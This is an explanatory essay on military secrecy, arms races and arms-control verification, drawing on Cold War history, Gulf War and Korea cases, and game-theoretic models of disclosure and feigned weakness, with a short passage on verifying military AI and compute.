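# Military Secrecy, Arms Races and Verification

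## Arms races, secrecy and verification: the basic ideas

Military secrecy is states' practice of hiding what their armed forces have and can do. It affects arms races because a state that cannot see a rival's forces has to guess at them. If it guesses too high, it buys weapons it did not need, and the rival may then feel obliged to respond. States have tried to break this cycle with agreements, and agreements between rivals usually need *verification*, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. Most of the vocabulary comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and one episode from it can introduce nearly all the terms.

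### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials had little way of learning how many missiles would follow. Moscow closed most of the country to Western travellers and harshly punished citizens who talked to them. For most of the 1950s, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Western intelligence had no secret source with access to the missile programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this lack of information by bluffing about mass production.

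The Americans had to guess the size of the Soviet ICBM force from a few flight tests and rough ideas about factory capacity. In 1960 the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, the Air Force expected about 200, and the CIA's figure fell in between. Then, in August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane together. More satellites followed, and by early September 1961 estimates within the government ran from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's published records, which called the official figure of 50 to 100 "probably too high". Later that month the intelligence agencies cut the official figure to between 10 and 25 in an estimate published by the State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range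 Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The missile gap favoured the United States, and Bird and Bird think it had probably done so since 1959.

The true number of Soviet missiles was *private information*, which is something one side knows about its own strength or plans that the other side cannot observe. The force's *capability* is what it could achieve if used. This is different from both the number of missiles and what their owner intends to do with them.

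The missile gap shows three things a rival may not know about a country's weapons: how many there are, how well they work and what they are for. American analysts thought the Soviet ICBM of 1957 flew reliably enough, but it was so cumbersome that the Soviet leadership seems to have decided around 1958 to field only a handful and wait for a better model. No photograph of a launch pad can settle what the missiles are for. The two sides were also not equally uninformed. The American press reported on American launch failures, and the Soviet embassy could read those reports, so Moscow had to guess mainly about American purposes.

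### What makes a build-up an arms race

An *arms race* is a build-up in which two or more states increase or improve their weapons largely in response to one another. Two countries that enlarge their forces at the same time are not in an arms race if their reasons have little to do with each other, such as an air force wanting a bigger share of the budget or a threat from a third country. In that case, neither would stop even if it knew everything about the other's forces.

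Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, came to believe that the Soviet-American build-up was a race in this sense. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) collects the key passages, including McNamara's 1967 claim that an "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels arms races whatever either side intends. It also quotes critics of the idea. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called it a "portentous tautology", and Harold Brown, who ran the Pentagon under President Carter, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* includes the criticism that American intelligence analysts for years took Soviet programmes as given and hardly ever asked whether they were partly responses to American ones.

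Arms races also differ in how the sides compete. In a race in numbers, each side tries to have more of roughly the same weapon, while in a race in quality, each side tries to replace what it has with something better. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in his 1958 essay *Arms Races* that races in quality are safer because they tend towards parity. His argument seems to assume that each side learns in time what the other has invented, but new inventions are often the most closely kept secrets. A race can also combine both kinds. A 1961 estimate put the Soviet Union at only 10 to 25 launchers, as if it had dropped out of the race in numbers, but forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, once the better missile was ready.

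### The security dilemma

A state can count its rival's weapons correctly and still not know what they are for. This uncertainty contributes to the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make others less safe, so they arm too. Suppose a worried state buys missiles only as a deterrent. Its neighbour can perhaps count the missiles but cannot inspect the motive, so it plans for the bad case and buys missiles of its own. The first state then concludes that it was right to worry, even though neither state wants a war. The problem is worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike and attacking is easier than defending, because it is then dangerous to wait and see what the other state intends.

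McNamara (1967) argued in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". He believed that the Soviet Union was not seriously trying to acquire the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but he could not be certain. He added that the question was in a sense irrelevant, since the United States would keep its forces strong either way. Those forces by then included 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Soviet officials later said that they had sought more ICBMs because they believed that Washington meant to stay ahead, and that they had not felt safe even when they had more (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

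George Rathjens of MIT, a member of defence science panels whom Krepon quotes, thought in 1969 that reducing uncertainty about both intentions and capabilities was essential to slowing the arms race. The chronology suggests that accurate missile counts alone would not have been enough. In December 1962, more than a year after satellites had dispelled the missile gap, McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it" because of the uncertainties.

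The security dilemma also assumes that states want only to be safe. If one state wants its neighbour's territory, the neighbour is right to be afraid, and seeing that state's forces more clearly will not reassure it.

### Why arming is puzzling

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). This spending is puzzling because much of it buys states a position relative to one another. Two rivals who each spend $100 billion a year and end up evenly matched would be just as evenly matched at $50 billion each. The same logic applies in principle to an unequal balance. If arming would let the stronger state extract a concession, the weaker one could grant it now, and both could keep the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that scholars find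 the same puzzle in war, which is a costly way to reach an outcome that the parties could have negotiated. The puzzle is harder for arming because arming is far more common than war.

The obvious answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole explanation. A state's resolve is hard to show to anyone, but its weapons programmes are not: it can let the other side in to look. And their model suggests that the looking does not have to be perfect. A state that has promised not to arm can try in secret, at a cost *k*, and in each period the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded yet, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, which is also the most that the cheater can lose when the deal collapses, and let *G* be what the new weapons would be worth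 to the cheater compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the attempt comes to light, through success or detection, multiplied by what the cheater then loses. The right side is the expected gain from trying, minus the cost. With invented numbers (λ = 0.1, *k* = 2, *S* = 20 and *G* = 100), the deal holds if the other party would catch at least a third of the attempts in each period. If the value of the forbidden weapons doubles to 200, it has to catch about nine in ten.

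So states do not strictly need to trust each other, and in principle they could monitor closely enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman argue that the *transparency–security trade-off* holds them back, because access that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival can exploit.

### Limiting weapons and reducing uncertainty

*Arms control* means agreed limits on having, making, testing, placing or using weapons. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, gives it three goals: to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre distinguish treaties that restrict access to the underlying technology, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from bans, such as the one on anti-personnel mines, and from caps on numbers, such as those New START placed on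 American and Russian nuclear forces. Other agreements regulate only how a weapon is used in war.

A *confidence-building measure* is a step such as notification, observation or a hotline that reduces uncertainty without limiting forces. President Eisenhower proposed a very large one at Geneva in July 1955. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Neither country would have had to give up any bombers. Eisenhower saw the plan as a beginning, because he thought no disarmament agreement could be reliable unless inspection and reporting covered every part of it. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, declined the proposal.

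Eisenhower's blueprint would have been a *declaration*, a state's formal statement of what it has, where it is and who works on it, made so that others can check it. One way to check is an *on-site inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place to examine compliance directly. A host worried about what else the inspectors may see can ask for *managed access*, inspection rules that let it shroud or withhold secrets unrelated to the agreement.

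*Monitoring* is the collection of evidence for verification, whether by flights, satellites or inspectors. States can do some of it without permission, using *national technical means*, the satellites and other sensors that observe a rival from outside its territory. Lamberth and Scharre note that the main Soviet-American treaties of the 1970s relied on each side to gather its own intelligence this way. In 1967, President Johnson said publicly of the satellites, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has," according to a document from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the American spy-satellite agency.

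Verification also requires judging the evidence, and people can look at the same photographs and disagree. In September 1961, when the other agencies lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, the head of Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50 and expected about 250 by mid-1963. Part of the difficulty was that analysts could not rule out a large hidden force without seeing every place where it might be, and they claimed good coverage of only "more than 50 percent" of the most likely areas. There was no treaty to verify in 1961, but anyone checking a treaty limit faces the same problem.

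### Two kinds of nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) clearly separates two activities that people often confuse when they borrow from the nuclear experience. The two activities have different purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The reactors and enrichment plants it visits are legal, and its inspectors try to find out whether anyone is diverting enough nuclear material to be useful for weapons, early enough to respond. A state breaks the rules by refusing the checks or by failing them. Panda and McKeon call this "intra-state" verification because it covers activity within one country.

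In a treaty between rival states, the parties may openly own the weapons in question, and each wants to know whether the other is keeping to the agreed limits, such as a cap on launchers or a ban on nuclear tests above a certain size. Verification has no standard form. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) had very intrusive rights, whereas the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty monitors for explosions from a distance. Panda and McKeon write that although technology has limited what verifiers could do, the main obstacles have been political.

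The distinction also applies to *compute*, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. Checking that a company's data centre is doing only what its owner declared resembles the IAEA's work. Checking that two rival armies are both respecting a ban on an AI weapon is treaty verification, and each army will accept inspectors much less readily than a power company does.

### What military AI includes

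*Military AI* is AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity because it is a general-purpose technology. They note that private industry develops most of it, and argue that banning all military uses would be about as practical as banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. Military AI is also hard to detect, because a weapon with sophisticated software can look just like one without it, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Analysts disagree about whether the competition amounts to an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that it does not, but warns that the belief in a race could itself push militaries to cut corners on testing. A more recent commentary from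 Notre Dame's Kroc Institute says that many in the American national security elite believe a race is under way and must be won. It cites the strategy that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced in January 2026 to make the American military an "'AI-first' warfighting force", and expresses doubt that an unrestrained race would make anyone safer.

### The order of the work

Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty between rivals should first find out whether the other side is building because of something it cannot see, and if so, what. A list of launchers will do little to reassure a government that worries mainly about what the launchers are for. If the build-up comes from an air force lobbying for its budget, greater openness abroad may have no effect.

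The parties should next decide how much to reveal. They should do this before choosing any measures, because agreeing to inspectors or overflights already settles much of what the visitors will see. They can then choose declarations, inspections, observers, flights or a combination. After that, they have to check whether the declarations are accurate and whether the inspectors would have caught any violation. They should also look at whether the other side's military planners have changed what they buy.

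## Why states hide military strength

Khrushchev bluffed about missiles that he did not have, but states also hide forces that they do have. This is harder to explain, because a strong state would seem to gain from a rival that knows its strength and gives way. One argument for hiding it runs as follows:

1. A state knows things about its own forces that its rival does not.
2. The rival can learn them only by fighting.
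3. A rival that learned them before the war would prepare better for it.
4. Nothing the state could gain by disclosure would make up for that loss.
5. The state should therefore hide as much as it can.

The conclusion does follow from the four claims before it. Whether it describes real states depends on whether those claims are true.

### Private information and bluffing

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the claim that states know more about themselves than their rivals do, and asks why two rational governments would ever fight when a negotiated deal would spare both the cost. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, the war is worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each values the war at $80, and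 no split of $100 can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information would agree about the likely outcome of a war, so their disagreement must come from private information. Sharing it would reveal a deal that both prefer to war, but he argues that each government also wants a good deal for itself, which gives it a reason to misrepresent its strength or its willingness to fight. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that can bring on the war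 it wanted to avoid.

In this account, weak states bluff about their strength, and strong states suffer for it. If strong states could easily prove their strength, they would, and bluffing would stop working because other states would take a refusal to show forces as a sign of weakness. Trustworthy inspections would solve the problem, and strong states would be the first to invite inspectors.

Knowing that states have private information is not enough to predict a particular war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why one crisis ends in war and another does not to explaining why a coin came up heads.

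Fearon also noticed a motive for secrecy unrelated to bluffing, which is that a state's plan to win may fail if the state reveals it. He wrote that the theoretical logic of this motive "has not been worked out". His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much recent reforms had improved its own army. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if the Russians had known all this. But the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

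### What an informed enemy can do

Lindsey (2015) formally modeled this motive in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*. To set bluffing aside, he assumed that a state can freely reveal its private information and that its rival will believe it completely. He then asked whether the state would still keep the secret.

In the model, the state with the secret has two ways to fight. Both sides know how well the "direct" option would work, but only the state with the secret knows how well the "indirect" one would. The rival has to choose which one to prepare for. The winner takes a prize worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by *c*. Each cell of Lindsey's payoff table lists the rival's payoff first and the secret-holder's second.

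| | Secret-holder fights directly | Secret-holder fights indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Rival prepares for the direct option | 1 − α*p* − *c*, α*p* − *c* | 1 − β*p* − *c*, β*p* − *c* |
| Rival prepares for the indirect option | 1 − *p* − *c*, *p* − *c* | 1 − αβ*p* − *c*, αβ*p* − *c* |

Here *p*, the balance of forces, is the secret-holder's chance of winning by the direct option when the rival has prepared for the indirect one. Correct preparation by the rival multiplies that chance by α, a factor between 0 and 1. β measures how good the indirect option is and defines three types of state. Compared with the direct option, the indirect option is better for a strong state (β = 1/α), equally good for a middle state (β = 1), and worse for a weak state (β = α).

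When *p* = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a strong state fights indirectly and wins with probability 0.8 if its rival has prepared for a direct attack. If the state discloses its capabilities, the rival prepares correctly and the probability falls to 0.4. A weak state fights directly and wins with probability 0.4 if its rival has prepared for an indirect attack, but 0.2 if the rival knows the state is weak. Disclosure therefore halves either state's chance of winning if secrecy would have left the rival wrongly prepared. Disclosure hurts the weak state because the rival stops guarding against an indirect attack that the state could not carry out.

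Disclosure also has a reward, which is that the two sides can settle and avoid the war. Lindsey assumes that they share the savings evenly. The secret-holder's share of the prize then equals its chance of winning against an informed rival, which is 0.4 for the strong state and 0.2 for the weak one. The middle state gets 0.3, because even an informed rival has to guess which of two equally good options it will use. Whether secrecy is better than settling depends on what the war would cost:

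| Type of state | Chance of winning if the enemy is wrongly prepared | Share of the prize after disclosure | Fighting with the secret intact pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These limits are too generous because they assume that surprise is certain. A sensible rival will sometimes prepare for the direct attack and sometimes for the indirect one. If it prepares for the direct attack with probability *r*, secrecy adds 0.4*r* to the strong state's expected result, compared with settling, and 0.2(1 − *r*) to the weak state's. Each will fight only if its gain is at least *c*. War is possible only if both are willing to fight, because if weak states never fought, the rival could infer from a decision to fight that the attack would be indirect. With these numbers, both conditions can hold only if *c* is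 no more than about 0.13.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the rival prepares for each option half the time. The strong state expects 0.5 from fighting and 0.4 from settling, so it fights. The weak state expects 0.2 either way and sometimes fights. The middle state expects 0.2 from fighting and 0.3 from settling, so it settles. This outcome also requires strong states to be fairly rare, because a rival that thinks it is likely to be facing one makes an opening offer good enough to keep the peace.

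The more a war would cost, the weaker this reason for secrecy becomes. Lindsey finds that war is most likely when the value of surprise is moderate. When correct preparation makes almost no difference (α close to 1), a state can disclose its plans at little risk. When it makes an enormous difference (α close to 0), the rival is so afraid of being caught unprepared that it makes the generous offer first.

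### Cases of showing and hiding

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 1,200 Union infantry under John Wilder were defending a railway bridge at Munfordville, Kentucky. They had already beaten off one Confederate attack when Braxton Bragg arrived with about 24,000 men and demanded their surrender. Wilder had no reason to take the Confederates' word for their numbers, so he asked to see their forces for himself. One of Bragg's commanders rode along the lines with him while he counted the artillery, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. Lindsey gives two similar cases. At the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander talk to captured officers from the force that had come to relieve him, and in 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria.

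Bragg lost almost nothing by showing his army, because Wilder's men were already surrounded and could do little with an accurate count of the enemy's guns except surrender. An army can often reveal its size with similarly little harm, but revealing its plan of attack usually does more damage because the defender can move troops to meet it.

The 1991 Gulf War is Lindsey's main example of a plan that was worth hiding. Iraq and the United States had similar expectations of a frontal assault on Kuwait. American planners expected 10,000 casualties, and Iraqi commanders thought that several thousand would be enough to make Washington negotiate. The Iraqis did not foresee the "left hook", an attack through the desert to the west, for which the planners expected between 3,000 and 5,000 casualties. The Americans could have proved that this attack was feasible. More than 80 percent of their satellite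 navigation receivers were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought, and Iraq controlled the desert and could have sent a few vehicles to test the ground. But Iraq would then have moved its defences. Without that warning, it kept its best forces in Kuwait, with more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches.

Lindsey infers from this that the surprise was worth more to the Americans than any deal they could have got by giving it up. That is plausible, but learning that American forces could navigate the desert might not have persuaded Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, so there may have been no such deal to reject. The atomic bomb is a more direct example of the choice between revealing a capability and hiding it, because American officials considered demonstrating the bomb to Japan. They decided against it partly because Japan might have moved American prisoners near the likely targets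 or concentrated its fighters against the bombers.

A state can also gain when a rival overestimates its strength. Early in 1756 the British had accurate information about the French force at Toulon, which could seize the British island of Minorca. They also had alarming reports that France was about to invade England. In fact the French had no troop transports in the Channel ports and had given up the idea by January, though they kept pretending to prepare. Britain brought in 8,000 Hessian soldiers to defend the English coast, kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel and left Minorca weakly defended. The French took it, and the Seven Years' War began in Europe. Lindsey calls this kind of overestimate "false pessimism". Fearon's account does not allow for it, since a state that overestimates its rival should simply offer more than it needs to.

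These cases illustrate the model without testing it, and Lindsey himself asks for more empirical work. The model also leaves out two things that matter for verification. One is that a rival might take the disclosed information and fight anyway, whereas the model assumes that disclosure leads to a settlement. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons before the two negotiate, and a pill can make the generals forget what they saw. Without the pill, neither side would show its secret weapons, because the other might break off the talks and use what it had learned to win. Real inspectors remember what they see, and Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control is based on a similar fear.

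Lindsey's model also leaves out peacetime, since a state that turns down the opening offer must either disclose its secret or fight. The United States and the Soviet Union kept military secrets from each other for more than forty years without going to war. The harm from a nuclear war would have far outweighed anything they were disputing, so the benefits of surprise in a war they were choosing to fight cannot explain their secrecy. They presumably kept secrets in case a war came anyway.

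### Pretending to be weak

In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) considers a state that would prefer to avoid war but has to consider what happens if it cannot. His example is China in the autumn of 1950, when UN forces under American command were advancing into North Korea. In late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were facing more than 440,000 UN troops. China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers across the border. They hid during the day, and any unit that had to march in daylight had orders to freeze when an aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot anyone who moved. The surprise attack that followed shattered the UN offensive.

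The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that China's secrecy was odd for a government that wanted to keep the Americans away from its border. A conspicuous early entry might have stopped them without a battle. Slantchev argues that China had contradictory incentives. It had to look strong to make the Americans hold back, but if they advanced anyway, it was better off looking weak because they would arrive unprepared.

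His model has one state make a demand. The other can accept, fight with what it has, or pay to mobilise more forces and then fight. The extra mobilisation is worth the money only against a strong opponent, so the second state mobilises when its suspicion that it faces one rises above a threshold:

threshold = (cost of mobilising − benefit against a weak opponent) ÷ (benefit against a strong opponent − benefit against a weak opponent)

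Suppose mobilising costs 0.10 and raises a state's chance of winning by 0.05 against a weak rival and by 0.30 against a strong one. Mobilising is then worthwhile only if the state thinks the probability that its rival is strong is above 0.2. A strong rival can keep that estimate from rising above 0.2 by sometimes making the modest demand that a weak one would make. It gets a worse deal if the state accepts, but if war follows, it fights an unprepared enemy. If the state starts out thinking its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong rival feigns weakness a quarter of the time.

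Slantchev finds that a strong state feigns weakness less often when the deception would do more damage. If mobilising would raise the rival's chance against a strong opponent by 0.55, the rival has so much to lose that its threshold for mobilising drops to a 0.1 probability that the opponent is strong. The strong state then feigns weakness only about one time in nine. A well-known danger of surprise can therefore make surprise harder to achieve, but it also leads the rival to arm against an enemy that is probably weak.

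Lindsey objects that Slantchev's strong state would reveal its strength if it lost nothing by doing so. That seems right, and it limits the argument to cases in which a state loses something by showing its strength. Korea was one such case, since American aircraft might have destroyed the Chinese columns if the troops had marched in the open. Slantchev suggests that the same mechanism could explain secret defensive alliances, which deter nobody but leave an attacker unprepared for the ally. He also thinks it may put democracies at a disadvantage. Leaders whose countries debate in public whether to fight cannot easily pretend to be less determined than they are, so they have to run a higher risk of war to get the same terms as a dictator.

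### Hidden weapons deter nobody

The argument for secrecy is weakest in its claim that disclosure brings no worthwhile gain, because a weapon can deter only a rival who knows about it. Green and Long (2017) illustrate this in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country, but an American general attacks before the Soviets have told anyone about the machine.

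Most weapons, such as tanks, can deter an enemy and still work once the enemy knows about them. What Green and Long call clandestine capabilities may stop working once the enemy knows about them, because they exploit a flaw that the enemy could repair. One example is a method of disabling a rival's missiles by attacking their software. A state that keeps such a method secret gets no deterrence from it. If the state announces the method without proof, the rival may not believe it, and if the state demonstrates the method, the rival may repair the flaw.

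Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that whether a state reveals a capability in peacetime should depend on whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how well its rival could respond. A state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the rival could easily counter. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had such a capability in the early 1980s, an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet military command, and it did not reveal it to the Soviets. A state risks little by revealing a capability that has substitutes and is slow to counter. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other sources, and changing the communications would have been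 expensive for the Soviet service, which was likely to resist reform anyway.

The American effort to track Soviet missile submarines supports the theory best, because the weapons stayed much the same while the American choice between hiding and revealing the ability changed. In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long explains that the United States guarded this ability closely in the 1960s. Tracking the submarines gave warning of Soviet war preparations that few other sources could provide, and the Americans thought the Soviets could fix the weakness once they understood it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. By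 the 1980s American officials had become confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines whatever they knew, and chiefs of naval operations began to discuss the subject in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

Walker's betrayal is about as close to an experiment as this subject allows, and it confirms that an informed rival prepares better. The evidence that disclosure helped in the 1980s is weaker. Long thinks the policy was "fairly effective", but the Soviet Union had so many other problems in that decade that it is hard to tell what the testimony added.

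A government can also show what a weapon does and hide how it does it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, and apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of any Soviet system for countering it. Holmes's *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long's article, recommends this approach in general and concludes that a state does not have to choose between concealing a weapon and revealing it. However, it is hard to judge how much a competent engineer could work out from what is shown. *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange by Allison, Herzog and colleagues, identifies a further risk that revealed technology will spread.

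Analysts disagree about whether disclosure helps once a crisis has begun. Long doubts it because a rival that backs down after seeing a secret weapon can repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks disclosure in a crisis works only if the state can lock in its gains. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more positive in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the think tank CSIS. Their formal model and historical cases suggest that states may reveal secret capabilities in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to lower the risk when both sides are threatening war, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The two views are compatible if a state in serious trouble is willing to give up a secret to delay the dispute by two years.

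Whether a state gains by revealing its strength can also depend on the presence of other states. *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) studies a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, and one player can publicly commit some of its forces to a single battlefield in advance. In a one-on-one contest, a weaker player never gains by doing this. When two players fight the same opponent on separate fronts, the one that can commit publicly sometimes gains, even if they are not allied.

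A state that discloses a weapon may not be trying to reassure anyone. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2021) recommends that the United States reveal weapons partly to make its rivals waste money on countermeasures. He thinks the best candidates are weapons that the rival takes seriously and would find slow and expensive to counter, especially if the United States already has the next step ready. He would even consider hinting at breakthroughs that have not happened. He notes that China long concealed new weapons to delay a response, then paraded its DF-21D anti-ship missile and DF-26 intermediate-range missile in 2015. Officials watching such a parade learn only what the host wants to show them. Such disclosure may well speed up an arms race.

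### When the argument for secrecy holds

Rivals can learn about the capabilities of most forces without fighting them. Flight tests gave American analysts their first evidence about Soviet missiles. Spies revealed the submarine tracking, and Japanese intelligence officers had a clear picture of Russia's weaknesses in Northeast Asia before 1904. Exercises also reveal information about a force, but a state cannot easily do without them. Holmes warns that a weapon too secret to practise with under realistic conditions may perform badly or fail, so a state that keeps its secrets perfectly may not know its own strength either. Wars against third parties also provide information. An article in War on the Rocks on American credibility after a military withdrawal argues that past operations can shape how others expect a force to perform.

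Lindsey points out that fighting shows each side roughly how strong the other is, but new opportunities for surprise keep appearing as the war goes on. By November 1950, China and the United States had plenty of evidence about how armies fought in Korea, but the Americans still failed to detect most of a Chinese army of 300,000.

It is hard to measure how often secrecy benefits a state, because the known cases are not a representative sample. Jensen and colleagues note that most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which leaves an uneven historical record. Secrets that nobody ever used or exposed are probably missing from it.

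A state has the strongest case for hiding as much as possible when its rival has no other way to find out, could quickly and cheaply counter what it learned, and cannot be trusted to keep a bargain afterwards. The case is stronger still if the state has no substitute for the secret and either expects war whatever it does or could withstand one. Plans of attack, the positions of hidden units and unrepaired flaws in an enemy's software often meet most of these conditions. The total number of tanks or missiles usually does not, because a rival can estimate it from outside and can seldom counter it quickly. A small force that depends on staying hidden is an exception, since an enemy may learn from an accurate count that it could destroy the whole force in one strike.

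## Testing whether uncertainty drives an arms race

A state can have good reasons to hide a force and still end up worse off if its rival overestimates that force and arms against it. Secrecy and build-ups often occur together, but that does not show that secrecy causes build-ups. A state that has decided to arm has more to hide, so the arming may explain the secrecy, or a bad relationship may explain both. To show that uncertainty drove an arms race, an analyst has to establish that planners had a wrong or very wide estimate of the rival's force, that they bought more because of it, and that the rival reacted to what they bought. The hard part is working out whether the same planners would have bought less with an accurate count.

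### Planning for the top of the range

Most planners prepare for a threat near the top of the range that their intelligence services give them, because buying too many weapons wastes money but buying too few may lose a war.

Suppose a government wants 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each missile the rival fires has an even chance of destroying one. If the rival has 100 missiles, the government needs 150. But its analysts can say only that the rival has between 50 and 200, so it prepares for 200 and buys 200. The analysts' range was correct, but its width led the government to buy 50 extra missiles. If the rival also wants 100 missiles to survive, it now needs 200 and doubles its force, so it ends up with the 200 missiles the government had prepared for.

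American planning in the 1960s did work somewhat like this. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* describes how McNamara tested his proposed forces by assuming that war would begin with a well-executed Soviet attack, with little warning, on American forces in their normal peacetime state. It also mentions the danger of provoking an arms race as an argument against a larger force. In the budget for fiscal 1967, McNamara sped up one new missile and ordered another that carried three warheads. He wanted a hedge in case the Soviet Union deployed both missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles, although he did not think this likely.

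### A worked illustration

A simple equation can show how much an overestimate might matter. Suppose each side builds

*x* = *r*(1 + *e*)*y* + *g*

where *x* is its own force, *y* is the rival's force, *r* is how strongly it reacts, *e* is its overestimate and *g* is a fixed need unrelated to the rival. If the two sides are alike, both come to rest at *g* ÷ [1 − *r*(1 + *e*)], provided that *r*(1 + *e*) is below 1. If it is 1 or more, each round of building calls for a larger one and there is no resting level.

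| Strength of reaction (*r*) | Fixed need (*g*) | Resting level with accurate estimates | Resting level if both overestimate by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 100 | 109.4 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 100 | 187.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | None |

In the middle row, each side starts at 100, believes that the other has 120 and builds up to 114. Each then builds up to about 126, and both continue rising towards 187.5. If only one side overestimates, it ends up with about 134 and its accurate rival with about 124, so one state's mistake can make the other build up too. If both sides overestimate, an error of about 43 percent would remove the resting level when *r* is 0.7, but only 11 percent would do so when *r* is 0.9.

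This example is only an illustration, since the numbers are invented and real states do not have a fixed *r* that anyone could look up. But it shows why counting weapons cannot settle whether uncertainty drives an arms race. With *r* at 0.7 and perfectly accurate estimates, a rise in the fixed need from 30 to 56.25 also moves the resting level from 100 to 187.5. An observer who saw only the two forces growing could not tell whether the cause was mistaken fear or new ambition.

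The equation belongs to a family that Lewis Richardson began in 1919. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) extends these models by giving each state both a true and an estimated strength, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds the time between ordering weapons and receiving them. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) points out a more basic problem, which is that states in Richardson's equations react automatically instead of making choices and never consider using the weapons.

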